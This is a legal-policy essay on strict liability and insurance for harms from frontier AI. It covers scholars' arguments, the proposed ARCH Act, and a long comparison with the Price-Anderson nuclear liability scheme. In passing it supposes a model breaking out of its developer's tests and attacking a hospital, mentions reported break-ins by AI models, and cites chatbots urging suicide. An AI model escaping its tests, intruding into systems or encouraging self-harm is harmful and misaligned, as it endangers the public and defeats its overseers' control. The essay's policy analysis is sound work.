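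The families could quote the industry on the degree of risk and the size of the possible harm. Law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The developer would answer that the statement expressed concern but did not estimate a probability. Severity can make up for a low probability, as it does for nuclear power, which the Second Restatement treats as dangerous regardless of location. But a judge would have no long accident record to go by.

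Porcaro expects somebody to bring a strict liability claim over stolen data or lost money. He concedes that such a claim would be harder than the hospital case, which involves deaths, because courts have traditionally reserved this doctrine for injuries and damage to property.

Whether frontier AI is in common usage depends on which activity the judge considers. Weil argues that training and deploying frontier models is clearly uncommon because it takes enormous computing power, so the real dispute under the Third Restatement is over the risk that remains despite reasonable care. Ramakrishnan expects this argument to weaken as more developers, including foreign ones, become able to build models with highly dangerous abilities.

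The commentary to the Third Restatement creates a more immediate difficulty for Weil. It treats supplying a town's electricity as an activity in common usage, even if only one company does it, because the wires reach most buildings. A court could easily take the same view of a chatbot that millions of people use every day.

Henson replies that the public has not knowingly accepted the risks of AI, because people often don't know when they are dealing with it. In a survey she cites, only 30% of Americans could identify all six everyday examples of AI they were shown. This reply works for software that an insurer uses behind the scenes to end a patient's cover, but is less convincing for a chatbot that people choose to open.

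Location matters for dynamite, which endangers fewer people in a desert than in a city. Software can do harm wherever the internet reaches, and Henson would drop the location factor for AI. The nearest equivalent may be the computer system where a developer tests a model, since a test on isolated machines endangers fewer people than one on machines connected to the internet.

Under the Second Restatement, the judge would also weigh the model's value to the community, which helps the developer of a widely useful product.

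The families would therefore probably lose if a criminal had used a publicly released model. They would have a better chance if the model had broken out of the developer's own tests and attacked the hospital. In that case, no criminal would have intervened, the developer itself would have been carrying on the dangerous activity, and testing a model's hacking abilities is hardly a matter of common usage.

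### The argument that negligence misses the decision to release

Weil wants courts to apply strict liability because he thinks that in negligence cases they examine the wrong decision. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court considers whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk. It doesn't consider whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to others. Similarly, Weil argues, a developer that runs all the standard tests is unlikely to be liable if somebody gets around the safeguards and uses the model to run a huge scam. The developer would probably escape liability even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

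Waiting until safety techniques improved might have been the responsible course. Under strict liability, a developer would have to seriously consider waiting, because following the industry's best practice would not protect it from liability. Weil adds that developers know their own systems better than any regulator does, and that liability gives them a reason to use that knowledge.

Weil develops the point in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, an unpublished manuscript of July 2026 that Ramakrishnan quotes. Weil writes that some failures come from emergent model behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent. In such cases "negligence doctrine has no purchase", because a court cannot name a reasonable precaution that the developer should have taken.

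Ramakrishnan thinks this misreads the law. A court can find that releasing the model at all was careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Lord Reid similarly said in the English case *Bolton v Stone* (1951) that people should not play cricket at all on a ground where they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk.

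Ramakrishnan also looked for cases in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions, and he suspects that a jury would punish a company that admitted releasing something it could not control.

He is right that negligence can apply to the decision to release. But *Lance* concerned a drug that allegedly should not have been sold to anyone, whereas most frontier models are useful to nearly all their users and dangerous in the hands of a few. A claimant would have to persuade a jury that the whole release was unreasonable despite those benefits, and a judge might end the case before it reached the jury. Weil's complaint is therefore overstated as a description of the law, but it may still be accurate about the outcome of many cases.

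### Unpredictable models and the cost of proof

Henson bases her case for strict liability on how hard AI is to predict. Her main example is software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, rather than a frontier model. The software predicted how much patients would cost, not how ill they were. Black patients had historically spent less on health care, so it tended to pass over black patients who were sicker than the white patients it selected. Henson finds that three of the six factors point towards abnormal danger: the risk of harm is high, the harm is likely to be great, and reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk.

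However, Henson's own account suggests that care would have helped a great deal. Researchers told the manufacturer about the problem, and together they changed the software to predict health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. A careful manufacturer might have done this from the start. Henson accepts that a court could find this particular harm foreseeable, in which case it would fall under negligence.

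Henson's other example fits her argument better. Researchers found that AI models could learn to identify patients' race from X-rays and other scans, but could not explain which image features the models relied on. Henson imagines a diagnostic tool that learns to do this without instruction from its designers and misdiagnoses black patients more often. The designers might have had no way to foresee the problem.

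Henson would therefore change the test for AI by removing the common usage and location factors and adding the inability to foresee harm even when the developer takes reasonable care. A court could treat the activity as abnormally dangerous on the basis of that new factor alone. Her rule would cover only injury and property damage, not purely financial loss.

This reverses the usual approach. The tannery in *Cambridge Water* escaped liability because nobody could have foreseen the contamination, and the Third Restatement requires a foreseeable risk. Strict liability is easiest to justify when someone knowingly endangers others, as a blasting company does. AI developers know that their models will sometimes behave harmfully, even if they don't know how. A court could treat that general risk as the foreseeable one, without needing Henson's new factor.

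Porcaro makes a more practical argument for strict liability, which is that it spares judges and juries the cutting-edge research they might have to work through in a negligence case to decide what reasonable care requires. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld writes that many scholars favour strict liability for a related reason, because they expect the opacity of AI decisions to make carelessness impossible for victims to prove. Geistfeld objects that the theory these scholars rely on biases the analysis towards strict liability.

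Porcaro wrote after a series of break-ins by OpenAI's models, including the one at Hugging Face. He suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it might each be liable for the full harm. He adds that state legislatures could adopt the rule, because tort law is mainly state law.

### The ARCH Act

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, issued the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, a model bill for state legislatures. The bill declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is an abnormally dangerous activity. A developer would be strictly liable if its model caused harm above a catastrophe threshold, and could not argue in its defence that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

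A judge would no longer have to weigh common usage, location or value to the community, but proving that the model caused the harm could still be difficult if, for example, terrorists had also used textbooks and a laboratory.

If several frontier developers contributed to a model, they would be jointly and severally liable, so victims could collect the whole loss from any of them. Suppose Company A trained a model, Company B trained it further, and the model then caused $2 billion of damage. The victims could demand the full $2 billion from Company A. If a court decided that Company B was 30% responsible, Company A could recover $600 million from it, provided Company B could pay.

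A company counts as a frontier developer only if it has carried out a training run using more than a set amount of computing power (provisionally 10²⁶ operations), or shares management with a company that has. If Company B were an independent start-up that had used far less computing power to remove the model's safeguards, it would probably be exempt. Company A would then bear the entire loss under the bill, even though Company B had made the model more dangerous.

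The bill also exempts businesses that build products on a frontier model, cloud companies, universities and ordinary users, if they are independent of the developer. According to its findings, developers use contracts to push liability onto businesses that have little ability to test or safeguard the models. The exemption is almost the opposite of Porcaro's suggestion that the host and the user pay. The exempted parties would remain liable under other laws, so a hospital that used a model carelessly could still face a negligence claim.

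For published weights, the bill makes the developer liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of them, or of any model derived from them, within five years of release. It's unclear whether this adds to or narrows the general rule, which has no five-year cut-off and does not mention foreseeability. If it narrows the rule, a developer could be liable for longer for a model it kept on its own servers than for one whose weights it published.

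Another clause cancels any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the bill. The drafters were clearly targeting the kind of contract described in the findings. Read literally, though, the clause could also cancel a developer's liability insurance, which they presumably did not intend.

### Misuse and blurred boundaries

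Without a statute like this, misuse is a serious obstacle to strict liability. Ramakrishnan notes that American courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to people who sell dangerous goods, as opposed to those who use them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a gun case, Oregon's supreme court held that the danger must be inherent in the activity and not come from improper use. The Third Restatement takes the same view of gun sales.

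Weil distinguishes AI from guns because nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers can build safeguards that block some harmful uses. The difference is real, but it doesn't clearly help his case for strict liability. If safeguards can separate good uses from bad ones, care reduces the risk, and Posner's reasoning favours negligence.

Ramakrishnan adds two examples in which strict liability for every misuse would be hard to defend. In one, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into someone's cryptocurrency wallet. In the other, a university carelessly adapts a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient receives the wrong diagnosis. He thinks a court would not make the original developer pay in either case without some evidence of fault. A general-purpose model also has so many possible misuses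 that its developer would struggle to foresee or insure against them.

Legislators could limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. The ability to send emails would not count, even if it helped someone spread malicious software. But Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone can draw this boundary clearly. A model that can attack a power grid by itself is dangerous, one that finds flaws in sophisticated software is less dangerous, and one that finds flaws in simple software is less dangerous still. Because the difference is one of degree, judging how much caution each model requires means comparing its risks with the reasons for releasing it, as courts already do in negligence cases.

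The ARCH Act partly avoids this problem because it depends on the harm that has occurred. Once a model has caused a catastrophe, nobody needs to debate whether it was capable of causing one. The bill would not cover the beginner who robbed the cryptocurrency wallet. Developers would still have to guess before release which abilities might lead to a claim.

### Benefits that the developer does not capture

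Ramakrishnan's broadest objection concerns the benefits that reach people who never pay the developer. For instance, a developer has to decide how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Most people who ask have good reasons, and the answer may help some of them avoid a dangerous mistake. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used an answer to harm themselves, it would make the model refuse far too often.

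The figures below are invented for illustration. Each feature causes $40 million of expected harm even with ordinary precautions, and earns the developer $20 million. The two features differ only in how much they benefit other people.

| $ million | Feature with large benefits to others | Feature with small benefits to others |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to the developer | 20 | 20 |
| Gain to everyone else | 80 | 5 |
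| Expected harm | 40 | 40 |
| Net effect on society | +60 | −15 |
| Developer's result if it does not pay for the harm | +20 | +20 |
| Developer's result if it pays for all the harm | −20 | −20 |

The developer would withhold both features under strict liability, even the one that society should want, and would release both under a negligence rule that examined only ordinary precautions, even the one that does more harm than good. Negligence would give the right result for both only if courts would hold that releasing the second feature was itself unreasonable. So the benefit argument depends heavily on whether negligence can cover the decision to release a feature, which is the subject of the earlier dispute between Weil and Ramakrishnan.

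Weil expects strict liability to do little damage to worthwhile innovation. He argues that if a new model's benefits exceed its risks, developers should be willing to go ahead with it and customers should be willing to pay the higher prices. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI makes the same point, that frontier systems should be profitable to build if they create more social value than social cost.

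That follows only if developers can charge for enough of the value. In the table, the developer would have to collect more than $20 million of the $80 million that goes to others before the useful feature paid for itself. It might collect that from paying customers, but not from people who never deal with it, such as those who avoid an infection because a doctor used a chatbot to diagnose someone else. Ramakrishnan gives vaccines as a precedent. Fear of liability has probably driven some useful vaccines off the market or reduced their production, and supply recovered after Congress shielded manufacturers from lawsuits.

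### Subsidies and legislation as replies

Weil replies, in a passage Ramakrishnan quotes, that governments should reward these benefits directly through grants, tax credits and prizes. Steven Shavell, a legal economist at Harvard, makes the same argument for dangerous activities in general. Developers would still pay for the harm they cause.

Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could measure the benefits of such a versatile technology. Even a generous subsidy might fail if it went to the company as a whole. A general grant of $50 million would not persuade the developer in the table to offer the useful feature, because the developer would keep the grant either way and the feature would still lose $20 million. The government would have to subsidise that specific feature, along with thousands of other decisions about what a model should answer. Ramakrishnan thinks no such scheme is likely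 soon, and that courts should not act as if one already existed.

The doctrinal objections are easier to answer, because they bind courts but not legislatures. A statute can declare an activity abnormally dangerous even if it is common, and can make developers liable for misuse. Ramakrishnan accepts this, but maintains that the benefits would still be lost.

He gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish the weights of a model with strong hacking abilities. If many comparable models are already available, publication might help a few attackers while helping many more organisations find and repair their own weaknesses. Under the ARCH Act, the developer would pay for a catastrophic attack but receive nothing for the attacks it helped prevent.

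The objection is weaker against the ARCH Act than against strict liability for all harm, because the Act would give developers no new reason to restrict programming lessons or advice on medicines. The objection would apply mainly to abilities that could contribute to a disaster, and the public may reasonably want developers to be overcautious with some of those. Help with making pathogens has far fewer legitimate users than help with finding software flaws, so a legislature could treat the two differently.

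### Inferring negligence from a malfunction

Ramakrishnan's alternative is to keep negligence but treat a clear malfunction as enough evidence for a case to go to a jury. The jury could then find for the claimant without further evidence of carelessness, but would not have to. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had taken reasonable care, much as the 1974 Act does in British criminal trials.

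American courts already draw a similar inference in some accident cases under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). It applies when the accident is of a kind that usually happens because someone was careless. A model that encourages a user to commit suicide, or confirms a psychotic user's delusion that his mother is plotting to kill him, has failed so badly that its developer probably missed an important test or ignored a known danger.

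Courts would need a definition of malfunction, and Ramakrishnan offers two. Under the first, a model malfunctions when it does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort, such as fraud, if a person did it. Under the second, it malfunctions when it violates a clear expectation of safety held by its users or other people.

The rule would save victims money and could improve their settlement offers. It would also help with a shortage of independent experts. Many of the specialists who test frontier models used to work for the developers, and some probably still own shares in them. Their organisations also depend on the developers for access to the models, which is a strong reason not to testify against those companies.

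One disadvantage of strict liability is that victims would have less need to investigate a company's internal conduct, and such investigations can reveal dangers to the public. Ramakrishnan expects the investigations to continue because evidence of serious misconduct can increase damages. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, the family alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week to release a model ahead of Google. OpenAI responds that it tested the model thoroughly.

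The malfunction rule and the ARCH Act would help different victims, as three hypothetical cases show.

| Case | Ordinary negligence | Malfunction rule | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot urges a distressed user to kill himself, and he does | The family must show how the developer was careless | The chatbot's behaviour is enough to reach a jury | Does not apply to a single death |
| A model suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and the patient dies | The family must show how the developer was careless | Probably no help, because the model did not clearly malfunction | Does not apply to a single death |
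| Attackers use published weights to shut down a region's power grid | Victims must show that the developer was careless, perhaps in publishing the weights at all | Uncertain, because the model may have worked as designed | The developer pays if the attack was reasonably foreseeable and came within five years |

The power-grid case is the hardest for Ramakrishnan's approach. The attackers could have removed the safeguards themselves, and a model that then follows their instructions has not obviously malfunctioned. The victims would have to persuade a jury that publishing the weights was unreasonable. Under the ARCH Act, they would not have to show this, but they could collect only what the developer was able to pay.

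## Nuclear liability and its cap under the Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s a serious reactor accident would probably have left the operator judgment-proof. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the US government's monopoly on nuclear materials and allowed private companies to build reactors. Most held back because insurers would provide at most $60 million of cover, and a company that caused more damage than that could lose everything it owned.

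The insurers had no accident record on which to base premiums and very few reactors among which to spread the risk, and the premiums would have been small compared with the possible loss. WASH-740, a government study of March 1957, estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), notes that equipment suppliers were as reluctant as the power companies. A firm that sold one pump for a reactor could have faced claims for damage across a whole region.

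### What Congress offered in 1957

The Price-Anderson Act became law in September 1957. It required reactor operators to buy all the private insurance they could get, which was $60 million, and committed the government to pay the next $500 million. The Act capped the industry's total liability for one accident at the sum of the two, $560 million, which was about 8% of the property damage in WASH-740's worst case.

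In 1975 Congress began to transfer the government's share to the industry. If an accident cost more than the private insurance covered, all owners of large reactors would pay up to $5 million per reactor. In November 1982 the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor, which brought the industry's contribution to $400 million. With $160 million of private insurance, this made up the full $560 million, so the government no longer had to pay anything for large reactors. Amendments in 1988 raised the charge to $63 million per reactor and the cap to over $7 billion.

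The table shows how much each party would have paid for an accident that reached the cap, in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. The 1978 figures come from a Supreme Court opinion published on the case-law site Leagle.

| | Private insurance | Charge on reactor owners | Government | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 60 | 0 | 500 | 560 |
| 1978 | 140 | 315 | 105 | 560 |
| November 1982 | 160 | 400 | 0 | 560 |
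| After the 1988 amendments | 200 | 7,140 | 0 | 7,340 |
| 2025 | 500 | 15,760 | 0 | 16,260 |

Reactors stay covered for as long as they operate, but the authority to cover new ones expires unless Congress renews it. Most past renewals lasted between ten and twenty years, and Congress used them to revise the scheme. In 2024 it extended the authority by 40 years, to the end of 2065, so the next generation of reactors will be covered without regular reviews of the terms.

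### An accident under today's system

Suppose a reactor accident causes $10 billion of illness, property damage and evacuation costs. The first $500 million comes from the liability policy that the operator must hold for each site. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, sells these policies. The average premium for a single-reactor site was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the NRC. Residents can't claim on their own home insurance, because all US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

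The owners of the 95 reactors in the scheme pay the remaining $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. This charge is called a retrospective premium because the owners pay it after the accident. The maximum premium is about $158 million per reactor, plus a surcharge of up to 5% if claims and legal costs exceed the two layers. The owner of the reactor that failed pays the same amount per reactor as owners who did nothing wrong.

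| | $400 million accident | $10 billion accident | $50 billion accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's insurance | $400 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Charge on all 95 reactors, with any surcharge | None | $9.5 billion | $15.8 billion |
| Charge per reactor | None | $100 million | $165.9 million |
| Left for Congress to consider | None | None | $33.7 billion |

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the limit on what owners must pay at $24.7 million per reactor per year, so they could take just over four years to pay for the $10 billion accident and more than six to pay the maximum charge. The limit protects them from a sudden demand they could not meet. Arceneaux and colleagues estimated that the companies they examined could afford between $20 million and $50 million a year per reactor.

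Victims may not have to wait that long. Under the Act (U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*), the NRC can ask Congress to advance the money and then recover it from the reactor owners with interest. If an owner defaults, the NRC can pay on its behalf and take a claim over the plant as security. Once a court finds that the damage may exceed the cap, payments above 15% of the available funds need the court's approval, so that the first claimants don't use up the money.

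The president then has 90 days to send Congress an estimate of the damage and a compensation plan. The Act commits Congress to take whatever action it determines to be necessary to provide "full and prompt compensation". But Congress has set no money aside, and a later Congress could decide that very little was necessary. The industry faces uncertainty too, since the Act expressly allows Congress to raise the extra money by taxing reactor owners.

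The cost of an accident could well exceed the cap. Arceneaux and colleagues collected operators' own estimates of the off-site economic cost of the most severe accident at their plants. The estimates ranged from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion.

Reactors below 100 megawatts are exempt from the retrospective charge. Their total liability is normally capped at $560 million, and the government still pays the part above their required insurance. Some of the small reactors that companies now want to build would therefore have much the same arrangement Congress offered in 1957.

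### Why the Act is not simply strict liability

The Price-Anderson Act guarantees a source of payment, but largely leaves the validity of victims' claims to the law of the state where the accident happened. Federal courts can hear these claims, and they apply state law unless it is inconsistent with the Act. The Act therefore doesn't quite fit the common description of it as strict liability in return for a cap, although most nuclear liability laws abroad do.

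In the 1960s many states still required victims of a nuclear accident to prove negligence, so in 1966 Congress added a rule for the worst accidents. If the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the operator and its insurers can't argue that the operator took reasonable care or that the victim was partly to blame. They also can't object that a claim is too late if the victim sues within three years of learning of the injury and its cause. A claimant still has to prove that the accident caused harm and what that harm is worth.

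The NRC can make this declaration only if the accident released a substantial amount of radioactive material, or caused substantial radiation, outside the site. The accident must also have caused, or be likely to cause, substantial damage outside the site.

The position is less clear for lesser accidents. Arceneaux and colleagues report that almost all states have now adopted strict liability, which makes the declaration less important. But they also report that most federal courts judge the operator by the NRC's limits on radiation doses, so an operator that stayed within the limits met its standard of care even if it could cheaply have released less. A minority of courts have applied state negligence standards or the NRC's principle that doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which is similar to Britain's ALARP. Victims of a small release may therefore have to prove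 something close to fault.

Proving the cause can be harder still. Suppose radiation from an accident raises the share of a town's residents who eventually develop cancer from 40% to 44%. One in 11 of the cancers is then due to the accident, but no doctor can tell which. If the law requires each claimant to show that the accident more likely than not caused their cancer, all of them lose, including those the radiation harmed.

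A presidential commission examined this problem in 1990. It concluded that many deserving claims would fail under existing law. But paying every exposed person who developed cancer would be extremely expensive and would charge the industry for illnesses it had not caused. Another option was to pay part of a claim when the evidence fell short of the usual standard. Congress held hearings on the report but took no further action.

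### Channelling in America and abroad

If a defective pump causes a reactor accident, neighbours can sue the pump's manufacturer as well as the operator under American law, but the reactor's cover pays the damages whichever of them is liable. Lawyers call this economic channelling, because it directs the cost to the operator's insurance and the industry's pool without changing who can be sued. Victims can claim against the operator without working out which company was responsible.

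Two international treaties, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, go further. They make the operator liable without proof of fault and generally bar claims against anyone else, a rule called legal channelling. The neighbours could not sue the pump manufacturer. The operator could recover what it paid only if its contract with the manufacturer expressly allowed it, or from an individual who had caused the damage on purpose. Both treaties let countries cap the operator's liability, but the Paris Convention now requires any cap for an ordinary reactor to be at least €700 million.

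The United States belongs to neither the Paris nor the Vienna Convention. It has joined the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, which took effect in 2015 and contains a clause that lets the country keep its own form of channelling liability. Member countries contribute to a shared fund, which would provide about $57 million for an American accident, very little compared with the domestic cap.

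Both forms of channelling save dozens of suppliers from each insuring against the same accident. But a supplier whose bad workmanship caused the accident may pay nothing towards the damage, so the operator has to check the supplier's work.

Liability still worries foreign investors. In March 2026, Japan agreed to help finance a $40 billion project to build small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama. By July its lenders feared that they might have to pay for an American meltdown, according to a Financial Times report in nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026). US officials had assured them that they would not, but nobody had put the promise into legal form. The Act covers anyone who may be legally liable, which on its face includes a lender, but the prospect of a very large claim still held up the deal.

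### The Supreme Court upholds the cap

In the 1970s, Duke Power was building nuclear plants in North and South Carolina. Two organisations and 40 people who lived near the plants challenged the cap in court, arguing that it could leave them without full compensation for a disaster. A federal trial judge agreed in March 1977. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977), the court found that the cap allowed property to be destroyed without compensation and irrationally placed the cost of nuclear accidents on a few citizens.

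The Supreme Court reversed this decision in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), and no justice dissented. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the cap was a rational way to encourage private companies to build nuclear plants. He also considered the scheme a fair substitute for ordinary lawsuits, because it gave victims a guaranteed fund and Congress's promise of further help. Without the scheme, they might have won a much larger judgment against a bankrupt company that could not pay it.

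The trial judge's objection about fairness is still a good one. A reactor supplies cheap electricity across a wide area, while the uncompensated losses from an accident would fall mainly on those who live nearby. The Supreme Court decided only that the Constitution lets Congress cap liability in this way.

### Three Mile Island

The first serious test came nine months later, on 28 March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children near the plant to leave, insurance staff were ready with money. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return what they didn't spend. Some families sent back a total of several thousand dollars. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

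The insurers eventually paid about $71 million. This was well below the $140 million of private insurance available at the time of the accident, so other reactor owners paid nothing. Arceneaux and colleagues divide the total into $42 million for claimants and $29 million for expenses, which means about 40% was spent on handling and fighting claims.

The accident did not count as extraordinary. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Determination* (1980) reports staff calculations that even an imaginary person who always moved to the most radioactive spot outside the fence would have received only between a twenty-fifth and a quarter of the doses in the NRC's criteria. Because the release was too small, the NRC did not need to decide whether the damage was substantial. It acknowledged some reservations about its criteria, since an accident could wreck a reactor and force the surrounding towns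 to evacuate without releasing enough radiation to qualify.

The campaign group Public Citizen had petitioned for the opposite result in July 1979. The NRC took more than 21 years to send its refusal, according to Public Citizen's *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary*.

About 2,000 people also sued over illnesses they blamed on the accident. A federal appeals court dismissed their cases in December 2003 because they had not shown that they received enough radiation to cause harm, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. A declaration in 1980 would probably not have saved these claims, because the plaintiffs would still have had to prove causation.

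Three Mile Island is good evidence that the insurers can pay evacuation costs quickly. The rest of the system is largely untested, because no American accident has yet cost the public more than the first layer of insurance covers.

### Fukushima and unlimited liability

When an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant in March 2011, a 1961 Japanese law made its operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), liable without limit and without proof of fault. The law excused operators after an exceptionally grave natural disaster, but the government did not apply that exception.

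TEPCO had to hold only ¥120 billion (then about $1.5 billion) in insurance or other security for the plant. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damage to the public exceeded $90 billion. Arceneaux and colleagues put the total at more than $200 billion, which appears to include cleanup costs.

No electricity company could pay such sums from its own resources. In 2011 the government set up a body to fund TEPCO's compensation payments. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators would repay the money over many years. The state took control of TEPCO in 2012. Unlimited liability cost the company's shareholders most of their investment, but most of the money for victims came through the state. In effect, Japan had to create after the accident the kind of shared fund that the United States had planned in advance.

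The American fund would probably have covered little more than half of the $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap would be $47.8 billion if three reactors on one site released radiation, because the retrospective charge would apply once for each reactor.

### The size of the subsidy

The critics who call the cap a subsidy also object that it gives operators less reason to be careful. The value of the subsidy for one reactor in one year is roughly

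S = p × (L − K)

where p is the yearly chance of an accident that exceeds the cap, L is the average damage from such an accident and K is the cap. If L is $56.8 billion, the highest of the operators' estimates, and K is $16.3 billion, the owners escape $40.5 billion of damage. With a chance of 1 in 100,000 a year, the subsidy would be $405,000. With a chance of 1 in 10,000, it would be about $4 million.

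Nobody knows the chance of an accident whose damage would exceed the liability cap, so published estimates of the subsidy differ widely. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell made the first well-known estimate in 1990. They used the premiums insurers charged for the limited cover they sold, and put the subsidy after the 1988 amendments at about $22 million per reactor per year. In 1998 Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office suggested about $600,000, but acknowledged that a broad range of estimates was plausible. The first figure is more than 35 times the last, even before adjusting for inflation.

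The two lower estimates are easier to reconcile with the NRC's view of accident risk. Arceneaux and colleagues put the chance of damage to a reactor core at 5% over ten years. If that figure covers all 94 reactors operating at the time, the chance is about 1 in 19,000 per reactor per year. Even if every such accident cost $56.8 billion, the subsidy would be about $2.2 million. The Three Mile Island accident damaged the reactor's core and cost the insurers $71 million, so the real subsidy would be far lower. But these estimates come from models of accidents that have hardly ever happened, and any error in the estimated chance of an accident would change the subsidy estimate in the same proportion.

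The nuclear industry's supporters say the scheme costs taxpayers almost nothing, yet companies have told Congress for decades that they would probably leave the business without a limit on liability. Both claims could be true, since a board may refuse a tiny chance of bankruptcy even if insuring against it would cost very little on average. The companies also had an obvious interest in telling Congress they would leave.

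### Whether the cap weakens care

Supporters reply first that removing the cap would not produce much more money. An operator with $10 billion of assets can't pay $50 billion, even if it is legally liable for it. TEPCO's liability was unlimited, and its victims still depended on the state. Under Price-Anderson, victims can at least draw on a fund shared by the whole industry. This is a strong argument for the fund but a weaker one for the cap, because Congress could have kept the fund and also made the operator at fault liable beyond it, up to the limit of its assets.

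The operator also faces large losses of its own, which the cap doesn't limit. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what the insurers paid over claims from the public, and the company lost its reactor. The NRC now requires operators to carry at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance for damage at each site. This insurance ensures that the plant gets cleaned up, but it also covers some of the operator's losses. How much a cap changes spending on safety depends on these losses as well as on the damages the operator avoids paying.

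The government covers the full liability of contractors at its nuclear sites, and Congress refused in both 1957 and 1988 to exclude damage caused by gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Congress added civil and criminal penalties instead, according to *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021), which was written for a group of those contractors. This arrangement compensates victims however badly the contractor behaved, but it leaves deterrence to inspectors and prosecutors.

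Licensing serves the same purpose for commercial reactors. No company can operate one without the NRC's permission, and the NRC can order changes or close a plant before anyone is hurt. The cap is therefore easier to defend while the NRC is strict. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to remove the ALARA principle from its radiation rules, without changing the dose limits, and to overhaul licensing and safety oversight, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). If these changes make oversight less effective, they will also weaken the case for the cap.

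Private inspectors add to the NRC's work. American Nuclear Insurers sends engineers to the plants it covers. After Three Mile Island, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other companies to evaluate each plant and reports the results to the plant's chief executive. The insurers' interest in preventing a catastrophe is limited, because they lose the same $500 million whether an accident costs $1 billion or $50 billion. Other reactor owners have more reason to worry about a badly run plant, since each could owe up to $165.9 million per reactor for another owner's mistake.

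## Proposals for nuclear-style liability and insurance for AI

Frontier AI developers resemble the first nuclear reactor companies in that they could cause more damage than they can pay for, and insurers have little experience on which to base a premium. Several writers have therefore proposed versions of the Price-Anderson Act for AI. The best known proposal is by Cristian Trout, who wrote it as an independent researcher. He later joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI risks, as he discloses in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026).

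### Trout's rules for Critical AI Occurrences

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes special rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid). Price-Anderson has a similar term, "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", but it requires substantial damage or the likelihood of it, whereas Trout's definition also includes near misses.

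The developer would be strictly liable for these events but could still argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit their own losses.

Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could claim only from the developer, not from the cloud company that hosted the model or the business that used it. The international nuclear treaties have the same rule, known as legal channelling. Trout argues that developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply, especially as models act more independently and users understand less about them. Exclusive liability also prevents one disaster from producing claims on dozens of companies' policies, so insurers can safely offer more cover to the developer.

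Finally, the law would cap the developer's liability. Like supporters of the nuclear cap, Trout answers the objection that a cap weakens care by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what a company pays. Suppose a developer with $50 billion causes $300 billion of damage. If the law set the cap at $150 billion and required insurance up to that amount, victims would receive three times what the developer could pay alone, and the developer would have to pay premiums on the full $150 billion. Trout doubts that a cap much above, say, $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects that they would reduce their activity instead.

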